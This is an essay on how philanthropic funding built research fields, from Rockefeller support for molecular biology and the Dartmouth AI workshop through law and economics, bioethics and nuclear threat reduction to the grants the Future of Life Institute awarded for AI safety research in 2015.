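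Abir-Am's distinction between tools and problems fits the case García Deister examines well, the discovery of how bacteria switch genes on and off. *Escherichia coli* makes the enzymes for digesting the sugar lactose mainly when lactose is present. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod of the Pasteur Institute in Paris proposed that a protein normally blocks the genes for these enzymes, and that lactose stops it. They shared a Nobel prize for this work in 1965. The foundation had supplied equipment to Monod's department in the mid-1950s. But it had not asked anyone to solve gene regulation, and Pauling did not include the problem in the list of central questions in biology that he sent to the foundation in 1945. Jacob, who was studying viruses that lie dormant in bacteria, and Monod, who was studying enzymes, arrived at the problem by noticing that their results might have the same explanation.

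Abir-Am's account is weaker on "colonisation". Physical scientists in the programme's spectroscopy projects at Chicago and Utrecht needed active biologists as partners, and the work at Chicago suffered when they had none.

### What the money changed

Weaver's idea predated his funding, which matters for the test of timing. Thomas Hunt Morgan's school of genetics was already predicting that the next great advance would be a chemical understanding of the gene, and physicists such as Bohr and Max Delbrück hoped for a revolution in biology. Flexner complained that Mason thought the programme was an innovation when it hardly was. The foundation could have accelerated this movement, but it did not start it.

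Weaver had a clearer effect on who did the work. Few of the people he funded under "biochemistry and biophysics" were conventional biochemists, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were absent. He preferred physicists, organic chemists and physiologists. Kohler finds that a new generation of biochemists, many of them from the programme, emerged in the late 1930s with skills in using isotopes and the ultracentrifuge. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver's staff also looked for researchers who crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems. Pauling's grants illustrate the change. Around 1930 Mason had funded him in a set of projects applying X-ray crystallography to chemistry. By 1938 the foundation was paying him to study haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

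This is evidence of a change in content, though for a limited number of people. Weaver himself reported in 1936 that a considerable part of his grants had increased the quantity of research without changing its nature. He saw the programme's real success in certain projects and changes of interest that he believed would not have happened otherwise. His examples included the work of Pauling, Astbury and the Copenhagen group. He was judging his own programme only three years after it began, but his admission about the other grants makes his claim more credible.

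The new biology outlasted the foundation's support. After the Second World War, the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and other federal agencies began to fund biology on a much larger scale. In 1951 Weaver proposed moving the foundation's money to other purposes, chiefly agriculture, and the foundation cut its support for biological projects in the United States. Two years later, James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in a Cambridge laboratory that, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, owed much of its equipment and staff to earlier Rockefeller grants. Federal officials could build on people and laboratories that Weaver had helped, but they took over before the discipline was fully formed, so it is hard to separate the lasting effects of the foundation's work in the 1930s from the effects of federal funding.

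The weakest part of the case for the foundation is the lack of good comparisons. Weaver called each research grant "an experiment without a control" and thought it foolish to measure formally what the money had achieved. The best comparisons available are rough. One is with the programme that Spoehr would have run, centred on enzymes, vitamins and photosynthesis. Spoehr would therefore have funded some of the same biochemistry, although probably with fewer physicists involved.

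Weaver's grants outside biology offer another comparison. He thought applied mathematics and meteorology were both weak in the United States before the war. He supported applied mathematics at Brown University and New York University for several years, and believed this had strengthened the country's technical resources for defence. He could get only modest grants for meteorology, because the trustees would not approve a regular programme, and he considered that effort much less successful. The contrast suggests that sustained support achieves more than a few small grants, but it rests only on Weaver's impression, and the war changed the demand for both subjects.

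Weaver probably brought physical methods into biology sooner than they would otherwise have come, though how much sooner is unknown, and he changed the training of biochemists in particular. The evidence doesn't support the claim that he created molecular biology almost alone, and his name for the field came to describe much work he had not planned.

### The Dartmouth grant

The Rockefeller Foundation also helped pay for the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. In early 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, approached the foundation about a summer workshop on machine intelligence. *Dartmouth workshop*, an encyclopedia article, records that in June he and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory, met Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research. Morison was unsure whether there would be money for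 such a visionary project. In September McCarthy, Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester sent a formal proposal, which contains the first known use of the term "artificial intelligence".

They asked for $13,500 for two months, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. He told McCarthy that his colleagues found mathematical models of thought hard to grasp clearly and were willing to make only "a modest gamble". Weaver knew more applied mathematics than most people and had supported early computers, but even he was restrained about the proposal and left the decision to Morison. IBM, Bell Laboratories and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, helped their own researchers attend.

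The conference produced few scientific results. McCarthy, in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), recalled that the money came through only in December, when most people had already made plans for the next summer, and he doubted that the organisers had spent it all. Some of those invited never came, most of the others stayed only briefly, and there was "no real joint work". Those already working on machine intelligence continued with their own approaches, and those who mainly worked on other things did not switch. McCarthy took one important idea from the visitors Allen Newell and Herbert Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw, a way of handling lists of symbols that he later used in the programming language Lisp. But Newell and Simon had been working on thinking machines since 1954, without the foundation's help.

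The name had a larger effect. McCarthy and Shannon had recently edited a collection of papers under the cautious title *Automata Studies*, because Shannon did not want to seem arrogant. Many of the papers disappointed McCarthy, and he wanted a name for the workshop that stated its goal openly. When he and Minsky proposed an artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958, Jerome Wiesner, who could help them start it, was enthusiastic. McCarthy thought that without the workshop, Wiesner would have given them a blank stare. McCarthy wrote this account from memory about thirty years later, and he said that a proper history would need documents and interviews.

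The grant helps explain why these researchers met in 1956 and how their name for the field became known. But the foundation did not choose that name and could not make everyone adopt it. Newell and Simon kept calling their work "complex information processing" for some years. A $7,500 grant also cannot account for the field's later laboratories and jobs. The foundation's funding for computer science peaked with Dartmouth, and in the following years most money for computing research came from the military and companies.

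## What happened when foundations built fields to change law and policy?

Some foundations have built academic fields to change the decisions that judges, doctors or governments make. The evidence is best for law and economics, because three economists have measured how the field affected court rulings. It is rougher for bioethics, nuclear threat reduction, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology.

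Open Philanthropy, an AI funder, has studied all of these cases. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) covers most of them. Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy after leaving MIRI, picked cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016.

### Law and economics

Scholars of law and economics judge legal rules by their costs, their benefits and the incentives they create. Suppose a $1,000 fence would prevent an accident that has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would do $50,000 of harm. The expected loss is $500, less than the price of the fence, so on the economic test a landowner who doesn't build it is not negligent. If the chance were 3 per cent, the expected loss would be $1,500 and he would be negligent. In criminal law, the expected penalty is the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught,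 so a state that catches few burglars can still deter burglary by punishing those few more heavily.

Muehlhauser takes the history mainly from Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). The field of law and economics began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. One of its founders, Aaron Director, came to Chicago on a Volker Fund grant that the economist Friedrich Hayek had arranged. Good ideas were easy to find. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he got tenure for pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

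Henry Manne did more than anyone else to build institutions for law and economics. He ran economics seminars for law professors, founded the field's first centre at the University of Miami in 1974, and set up fellowships for economists to take law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 went on to academic jobs, mostly in law schools. The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative donor, learned about the field from Manne and began paying for programmes at elite law schools in the early 1980s. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up, and eight more opened Olin programmes between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million in the second half of the 1980s, and Olin remained its main donor for more than ten years after that.

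Olin helped turn law and economics from an existing specialism at a few schools into a normal part of leading law schools. Its money may have mattered less than the quality of the ideas, and nobody has compared the schools that received Olin programmes with similar schools that did not.

Conservative donors did much worse with another project of the same period. They funded regional public-interest law firms that depended on local businessmen, who tended to drop their free-market principles whenever state intervention suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised almost the whole effort. He advised donors to organise by issue instead of region, rely less on business and compete over ideas in universities. Many foundations followed this advice and moved money to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers, and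 to a second generation of law firms, which brought important cases to the Supreme Court and won some of them. The donors' politics had hardly changed, so the design of the organisations probably explains part of the improvement. But by then the donors also had more experience, and there were more conservative lawyers.

### The judges who studied economics

From 1976 to 1998 Manne's centre also ran a two-week economics course for federal judges at a beachside hotel, with all expenses paid and families welcome. Corporations and pro-business foundations supplied much of the money. Manne recalled that he wrote to eleven large companies, stressing antitrust law, and that each gave $10,000 within a couple of months. The lecturers included the free-market economist Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson, though George Priest, who taught there, said the liberals were kept to harmless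 topics. Judges appointed by both parties liked the course. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who thanked the organisers for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses".

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, estimated how the course affected judges' decisions. They matched attendance records with about 200,000 decisions of the federal appeal courts from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences that trial judges imposed from 1992 onwards. They studied only judges who attended at some point, because judges who never attended already ruled differently from those who did. They compared each judge's change after the course with the change among colleagues on the same court who had gone earlier or would go later.

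If a judge votes against a government agency in 40 per cent of cases before the course and 60 per cent after it, while these colleagues go from 40 to 44 per cent over the same years, the estimated effect is 20 minus 4, or 16 percentage points. This comparison is fair if the judges hear similar cases and did not choose the year of the course because their views were already changing. The first condition is met because courts assign cases more or less at random. The second is plausible because the organisers admitted judges in order of application and the course was full for most of its first decade, so late applicants had to wait.

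| Outcome | Estimated change after the course | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | Up 0.3 standard deviations | Fades in the long run |
| Appeal votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points | Some judges may already have been moving this way |
| Conservative appeal votes in economic cases | Up 5–30 points | Small hand-coded sample |
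| Antitrust votes | No clear change | About 100 cases |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up 6 points | An earlier trend is possible |
| Length of sentence | Up about 20% | Depends more on the statistical model |

The change in language is the most direct evidence that judges absorbed the course. Ash and colleagues scored each opinion by how close its vocabulary was to terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". The scores rose after judges attended, with no significant trend beforehand. They rose most in the early years, when these ideas were new to most judges. The judges did not start writing more like law professors in general, or using more statistics.

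The result for agency votes is larger but less secure. In several versions of the analysis, judges were already changing their votes in the three years before the course, so some may have signed up because they were becoming more conservative. In other reasonable versions, that earlier trend disappears and the effect remains. But the results for both language and agency votes do not hold if the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases, instead of counting each judge's year equally.

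The sentencing result is surprising because criminal law was a minor part of the course. The chance of prison rose by 8 percentage points for crimes other than drug offences, while the estimate for drug offences was 4 points and not statistically significant. Friedman liked to open his lectures by arguing for legalising drugs, so the pattern fits what the judges heard. That makes it better evidence of the course's influence than harsher sentences for all crimes would be. It is only suggestive, though, because the estimate for drug offences does not rule out an effect.

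The 2022 working paper by Ash and colleagues also listed more conservative rulings in economic cases and weaker antitrust enforcement among its main findings. The abstract of the published article, *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026), mentions neither. These two results are based on the least data, and antitrust was the subject Manne had used to raise money.

The course may have noticeably changed the law as a whole. The lowest estimate of its effect on judges' votes in economic cases is 5 points, and 40 per cent of appeal judges attended, which implies a shift of 2 points across all appeal judges. Conservative voting rose by about 20 points between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, so the course could account for a tenth of the rise. That calculation assumes the effect lasted, which the study's main design cannot test because judges in the comparison group later took the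 course themselves. Manne's centre also kept sending material and invitations to former students, and the Republican appointees among them became more likely to join the Federalist Society. The estimated effect may therefore include the influence of people judges met through the course.

### Bioethics

Until the 1960s, Americans generally regarded doctors as the authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, raised questions that most doctors saw as a distraction from medicine. Theologians and philosophers took up these questions, and foundations paid some of them to do so full-time. Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center in 1969 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, two rich individuals and a federal agency for the humanities. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation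 paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

These centres had experts and texts ready when government commissions and courts needed them. Tom Beauchamp, an early recruit to the Kennedy Institute, wrote most of the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out principles for research on human subjects. He also wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with James Childress. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. The share requiring one had reached 84 per cent by 1984. Many teachers used Beauchamp and Childress's book because the medical profession had produced no textbook of its own. Generations of doctors therefore learned to discuss ethics in terms of the book's four principles: autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm.

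Hospitals changed just as quickly. A survey published in 1983 found ethics committees in 4.3 per cent of larger hospitals. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set them up and published a model bill. By 1985 about 60 per cent had one, and in 1988 the hospital accrediting body began to require a committee or an equivalent. Bioethics now had what Pierson would call mechanisms of reproduction, since medical schools and hospitals had their own reasons to employ people trained in it.

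Muehlhauser puts the early funding at $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without it, though he says this is hard to know. He also says the funders "got lucky" in how much their work achieved. Much of that luck came from the American Medical Association, which had decided in 1903 to let each doctor interpret its ethical principles personally and kept this policy into the 1970s. The historian Robert Baker, whose account Muehlhauser finds the most convincing, points out that Europe had the same new technologies, but its medical societies had kept their authority over ethics. The Dutch society negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists any major part. Baker's comparison suggests that money for ethicists would have achieved less in America if doctors there had wanted to keep authority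 over ethics. The comparison would be a stronger test if we also knew how much money European ethicists had.

### Nuclear threat reduction

In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, started a programme on avoiding nuclear war. Over the next few years, it and the MacArthur Foundation paid for research and for meetings between American and Soviet experts. In 1989 MacArthur gave $5 million to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where researchers were developing ways for the two countries to work together to make their weapons safer. By late 1991 a Carnegie-funded team at Harvard under Ashton Carter had written *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of what might happen to about 27,000 nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union fell apart.

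On 13 November 1991 Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had to withdraw a proposal to spend defence money on aid to the Soviet Union. Six days later Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter to brief Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, and Carter stayed to draft a bill with their staff. On 21 November Carter repeated the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate passed the Nunn–Lugar amendment by 86 to 8 later that month, and President Bush signed it on 12 December. By 2009 the programme had helped to dismantle or eliminate 7,514 warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles.

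In a background paper on its grants, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) wrote that the Harvard report "in turn led to" this law. In *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a review of the evidence written for Open Philanthropy, Soskis (2013) gives the foundations a smaller role. Nunn had met Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow that August and come home worried about the weapons. The senators' staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived, and Soviet officials and analysts were in Washington asking for help. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed such a law without the report, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed mattered because the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

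Carter briefed senators in the same few days that Lugar, a Republican, gave the effort bipartisan support and Soviet visitors gave senators their own briefings. The short interval is strong evidence that these events together changed votes, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to the report. Soskis notes that some accounts nevertheless treat the failed proposal as a scientific control and Carter's briefing as the thing that changed. A member of the Harvard project later said that Congress might have had nothing to put in its bill without the study, and that the researchers could never have made policy without the senators.

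The grants also had a slower effect through people. William Perry, who led a Carnegie-funded team at Stanford, became secretary of defence under President Clinton, and Carter became an assistant secretary responsible for the programme. (AI funders later paid for policy fellowships partly in the hope of similar careers.)

Later nuclear grants produced far fewer visible results. One former MacArthur grantmaker, who had helped give away $50 million between 2002 and 2006, spent years trying to determine what the money had achieved, according to American Diplomacy's *Foundations Can Play a Role in International Peace and Security* (2010). MacArthur then set a more ambitious goal, to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminate existing stocks. Between October 2014 and June 2020 it made 228 grants worth $100.8 million towards that goal. An outside evaluation, *2020 Evaluation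 & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), credits the grantees with contributing to a few national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina. It found little evidence of the transformative changes the strategy needed, partly because the Trump administration distrusted the treaties that grantees were trying to protect.

MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to leave the nuclear field. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, by staff members Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, explains that they "did not see a line of sight" to the programme's goals in the time available. MacArthur estimated that it had supplied about 45 per cent of philanthropic money for civil-society groups working on nuclear issues. It spent roughly another $30 million on a gradual exit, and its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* reports that many core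 organisations made progress in finding new donors. But in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees said that nuclear security had suffered more than the other fields MacArthur was leaving.

In April 2025, Carnegie and three other donors formed a consortium with $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). MacArthur alone had been giving more than three times as much per year. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first call and awarded 12 grants, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The law these foundations helped pass received federal funding, but the researchers still depended on a handful of donors more than thirty years later.

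### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology survived largely on philanthropy, but neither field grew much. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures once medicine can no longer save them, in the hope that doctors will one day revive them. In roughly fifty years, companies preserved only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal, from the 1980s, for tiny machines that could build almost anything by placing individual atoms.

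Muehlhauser suggests that advocates of cryonics and nanotechnology made two mistakes: they appealed to the general public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the scientists whose help they most needed. The publicity irritated those scientists, some of whom wrongly believed that it had also brought in a lot of money. According to a history by Mike Darwin, who is a cryonicist and not a neutral source, cryobiologists changed the rules of their professional society to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels. In nanotechnology, chemists attacked Drexler's ideas in print. When the American government set up a large nanotechnology programme in the early 2000s, the money went mainly to chemistry and materials science. The programme included almost nothing of what Drexler had proposed, even though his writing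 had helped to make the word "nanotechnology" famous.

A simpler explanation for both failures is that the scientists doubted that revival or atom-by-atom assembly would ever work. Muehlhauser acknowledges this and is very unsure whether the advocates' behaviour made a difference. He does not offer an example of a field whose claims were equally doubtful but whose advocates behaved better, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

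### Features of the fields that lasted

Fields usually gained lasting influence when an institution with its own income or authority adopted them. Medical schools and accreditors adopted bioethics, and law schools adopted law and economics. The John A. Hartford Foundation deliberately sought this kind of adoption for geriatrics, the medicine of old age. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. It had also worked with grantees to put questions about older patients into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject even without a grant.

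It also helped to have finished work available when events created a demand for it, as with Carter's report and the bioethics textbook. Supporters of neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, likewise spent decades developing their ideas before the economic troubles of the 1970s discredited their rivals. Donors can fund this preparation, but they can't arrange the crisis that creates the demand, and if none comes the work looks like a waste.

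Relations with experts in neighbouring fields also mattered, though less simply than the story of cryonics suggests. Manne won over lawyers by teaching them economics and training economists in law. Bioethicists annoyed many doctors but still prospered, because courts, commissions and hospitals wanted their advice. Hostile experts probably do the most damage when they control the jobs, journals and public money that a new field needs, as chemists did in nanotechnology.

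Having rich beneficiaries is a less reliable predictor of a field's success. Muehlhauser thinks neoliberalism succeeded largely because its policies favoured big business and wealthy people, who could afford to promote them, and he warns that its methods may not work for ideas without such backers. Law and economics had some of the same advantage, but environmentalism lacked it and grew mainly through large numbers of small donors. One of environmentalism's best legal tools came almost by accident, from vague wording in a 1969 law that courts read as requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. The main environmental groups had played almost no part in passing that law.

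### What Open Philanthropy could learn from these cases

Muehlhauser's main finding is that the obvious ways to build a field often work. Donors have repeatedly paid for workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals, and many of the fields they supported grew. But he also found that fields differ enormously in who funds them, how actively donors direct the work, and how much of their growth comes from outside events, so a method that suits one field may fail in another.

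He said he had examined only bioethics fairly thoroughly. He had spent less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and trusted Teles's book on it because other sources broadly agreed with it. He warned that his impressions of the remaining cases were even more likely to be wrong.

Muehlhauser's selection of cases is a bigger problem. He drew candidates partly from a list of philanthropic successes and an almanac that celebrates American giving. Suppose donors paid for workshops and fellowships in 100 young fields, and ten of the fields flourished. A researcher who studied only those ten would find workshops and fellowships in every one and might conclude that they work, even though they had failed in the other 90. Including cryonics and nanotechnology helps a little, but both are famous, and the failures most useful to a donor are fields so small that nobody wrote their history.

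Funders' memories add to the bias. Open Philanthropy's (2014) notes of an October 2014 conversation with Carl Robichaud, who made nuclear grants at Carnegie, list policy advances in which philanthropy had played an influential role, including Nunn–Lugar. Donors have more reason to remember a grant that came before a landmark law than to keep track of reports that legislators ignored. MacArthur is a useful exception because it published a disappointing evaluation.

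Open Philanthropy took this history seriously and kept funding research on it. Its *History of Philanthropy* (2022) lists studies it had commissioned on subjects from health insurance to nuclear weapons. One was on the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss disarmament. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, called that case particularly interesting for the reduction of global catastrophic risks. However, commissioning these studies does not show that Open Philanthropy followed the precedents, and the dates rule out some influence. Open Philanthropy had the Nunn–Lugar review before it made any large AI grants, but Muehlhauser's report appeared in April 2017, two years after it had hired Dewey to work on AI risk.

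## What did the first large AI safety grants pay for in 2015?

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity run almost entirely by volunteers, held the first open competition for research on keeping AI safe. It awarded about $6.7 million to 37 projects, with most of the money coming from Elon Musk. More than a quarter of the total went to forecasting and policy for advanced AI, mainly to a new centre under Nick Bostrom. Most of the rest paid for computer science, but some went to subjects that people now consider part of AI ethics or governance, such as legal liability and autonomous weapons.

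### From Puerto Rico to the call for proposals

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days to discuss the future of AI. Musk and prominent AI researchers attended. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder who was already a donor to MIRI, paid for the whole conference.

An open letter from the meeting argued that researchers had done well at making AI effective and should now also study how to make it "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, and by the end of the year it had more than 8,600 signatures. People could sign it whether they worried about faulty software in cars or about superintelligence, so the signatures show that many researchers thought the subject mattered, but not which danger they thought should take priority.

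Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute on 15 January. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the press release, which Robohub carried. The institute's call for proposals, issued the same month, used the phrase "robust and beneficial" instead, but within a year the institute was calling the winners "AI safety research teams".

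A research-priorities document accompanied the call and suggested questions in economics, law, philosophy, computer security and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software does what its designers specified. It also proposed work on systems that would surpass people at most mental tasks. The call, reprinted in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, offered roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project and up to $2 million for a centre on AI policy. Applicants had until 1 March to send a short proposal, and the institute then invited some of them to write a full one. About 300 researchers and groups asked for a total of $105 million. Sixteen reviewers assessed the proposals, and the institute announced the winners on 1 July. About one applicant in eight received a grant, and the awards came to 6 per cent of the money requested.

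### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Musk's money covered only $6 million of grants in this round. Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk a priority that March, followed the competition closely in case good proposals went unfunded. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and concluded that some good proposals would go unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. Its staff attended the reviewers' final meeting in late June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel thought strongest.

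Musk's terms also risked leaving some of his money unspent, as Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains. The institute had to spend his money evenly, $2 million a year for three years, but all the projects started at about the same time. If one-year projects took $300,000 of the first year's money and three-year projects took the other $1.7 million, the three-year projects would need only $1.7 million in each of the next two years, and $600,000 of the $6 million would go unused. Open Philanthropy's money had no such condition. Lempel also helped rearrange the budgets of about ten projects to fit Musk's schedule.

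Open Philanthropy also wanted the competition itself to go well. It feared that talented academics would lose interest in AI safety if reviewers rejected their good proposals. It thought that without its grant, the competition would almost certainly not have funded the extra projects, but that some of them would probably have found money elsewhere. This is Open Philanthropy's own estimate, though it had little reason to understate the effect of its grant.

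The people running the competition knew many of the applicants. Daniel Dewey, then at FHI, helped to administer it, and FHI won the largest award. Dewey was also a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. MIRI submitted two proposals, and its former director, Muehlhauser, then worked at GiveWell. Open Philanthropy disclosed all these ties. It judged that the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing AI safety community, though it was not an independent judge. The awards partly support this view, since MIRI and Bostrom's centre received just over a quarter of the money. Most of the rest went to university computer scientists, including the current presidents of two leading AI associations.

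### The 37 grants by subject

The institute published the recipient, title and amount of every grant. Its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, includes a summary of each project. The table puts each grant in one group by the main question in its summary, regardless of the recipient's employer or later career. The amounts add up to $6,704,830, although the institute has given totals of $6.5 million, $7 million and $7.1 million.

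| Main question | Grants | Thousands of dollars | Share | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and policy for advanced AI | 5 | 1,794 | 27% | Bostrom, Baum, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Selman |
| Making AI software reliable and secure | 8 | 1,360 | 20% | Aiken, Dietterich, Ermon, Li, Liang, Platzer, Rubinstein, Ziebart |
| Learning what people want | 5 | 740 | 11% | Christiano, Evans, Ouyang, Russell, Sotala |
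| Giving machines moral rules or judgement | 3 | 675 | 10% | Conitzer, Rossi, Weld |
| Controlling machines that may surpass people | 5 | 632 | 9% | Fallenstein, Herd, Kumar, Steunebrink, Weller |
| Law, weapons and professional ethics | 4 | 559 | 8% | Asaro, Roff, Wendell Wallach, Wooldridge |
| Jobs, markets and economic design | 4 | 545 | 8% | Parkes, Vardi, Webb, Wellman |
| Explaining a machine's decisions | 1 | 200 | 3% | Veloso |
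| Training students | 2 | 200 | 3% | Salamon, Steinhardt |

Several grants could go in a different row. David Parkes wanted to use economic theory to design rules for large numbers of interacting AI systems, which is as much computer science as economics. It is less certain which rows count as ethics or governance. Projects in the four rows on moral judgement, law, economics and explanation received 30 per cent of the money. If teaching machines moral rules counts as safety instead, that share falls to 19 per cent. If Bostrom's policy centre counts as governance, the share rises from 30 to 52 per cent. Applicants in 2015 did not have to choose between these labels, because one competition covered them all.

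### The centre and the technical projects

Bostrom's $1.5 million grant was more than four times the size of the next largest and nearly as much as FHI and MIRI together had spent on AI safety in 2014. It paid for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre to develop policies for governments and companies before anyone built machines more capable than people. Bostrom's proposal cited nuclear fission as a case where policy had often come after the technology. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on responses to smarter-than-human machines. Most of the competition's policy money therefore went to an institute in Oxford's philosophy faculty, run by philosophers, that already saw AI mainly as a long-term risk.

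The projects on learning human preferences shared Hibbard's view that machines would have to learn what people value. A machine could infer a person's preferences from their behavior, but people make mistakes. Suppose a driver who wants to get home quickly takes a slow road because she does not know a faster one. A program that assumes she always chooses the best route will conclude that she likes the slow road. Owain Evans received $227,212 to develop methods that allow for such errors, as well as for impulsiveness and procrastination. Stuart Russell received $342,727 for related work. He observed that people's failure to cure cancer is not evidence that they don't care about it. Paul Christiano received $50,000 for work on a system that does what its human operator would have told it to do if involved.

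Most of the reliability projects dealt with how machines handle unfamiliar situations. A self-driving car that does well in ordinary traffic may fail badly in a natural disaster and give no sign that conditions have changed. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, planned algorithms that would detect such changes and request human help. He said the grant would "launch" this work. André Platzer proposed to extend a verification tool he had already used on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Dietterich's project is better evidence than Platzer's that the money changed what researchers did, though his statement appeared in the funder's press release.

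Only two of the 37 published grant descriptions mention deep learning, the method behind most of the later progress in AI, and those two grants came to $141,642. Open Philanthropy noticed the gap at the time and suggested that the institute's advice to finalists might explain it. The institute had told them that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because the money no longer justified the work of applying. The advice seems to have affected the budgets, since four of the 32 project grants fall between $98,000 and $100,000.

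### The projects on ethics and governance

Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 to develop robots that could explain their actions. She worked with mobile robots that run errands in buildings, and her summary is about their users, who would be able to ask a robot why it had done something and then correct it. Explanation later became a central demand in AI ethics, but usually on behalf of people denied a loan or a job by a system.

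Peter Asaro's $116,974 grant was for a study of liability. If an AI shopping assistant breaks the law in a way its maker could not have predicted, it is hard to blame the maker, and a court cannot punish the software. Asaro planned a book on who should pay. He told a reporter, in an article reposted by Stanford CIS, that AIs would be largely indifferent to people and could do great harm if badly designed, concerns that would have been familiar to MIRI.

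Heather Roff received $136,918 to define "meaningful human control" of weapons, a phrase governments were using at the United Nations without agreeing on its meaning. She also planned a public database of existing weapons that selected or tracked targets partly by themselves, and wrote that the problem was not a distant one. Michael Webb received $76,318 to study taxes in an automated economy. If machines put many people out of work, the government needs more tax from those still working, but higher taxes discourage the effort that produces new technology. Webb wanted to calculate the best policy for each stage of the transition to automation.

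Vincent Conitzer received $200,000 for a system that would make moral judgements. He pointed out that most AI systems choose by consequences alone, whereas people also consider rights, promises and intentions. His team planned to survey people and read moral philosophy to find out which features matter, then build them into software. Like other work in machine ethics, the project was about how a machine could judge well, not who should decide whether to use it.

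These five projects received $730,210, or 11 per cent of the total.

### What "robust and beneficial" left out

The call's stated aim was AI that benefits society, with the condition that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It covered privacy, liability, weapons and jobs. One of its computing questions was how to prevent a system that meets its formal requirements from having unwanted consequences. That wording did not exclude research on discrimination, since a résumé model can meet a requirement to predict a manager's choices accurately and still mark down Black applicants.

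Other parts of the call made such research unlikely to win a grant. Reviewers were to favour work that would help keep AI beneficial even if it became far more capable, including work on present problems that was likely to be a first step towards that goal. Friedler and her colleagues, who had just worked out how to remove information about race from data, would have had to explain how their method would help control much more powerful machines. The phrase "what we want" also doesn't specify whether the employer's wishes count or the rejected applicants'.

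None of the 37 summaries mentions discrimination by race or sex, although the FAT/ML workshop had met a month before the call. The funder's framing may have kept such work out, but the institute kept the rejected proposals confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers turned down projects on discrimination or nobody submitted one.

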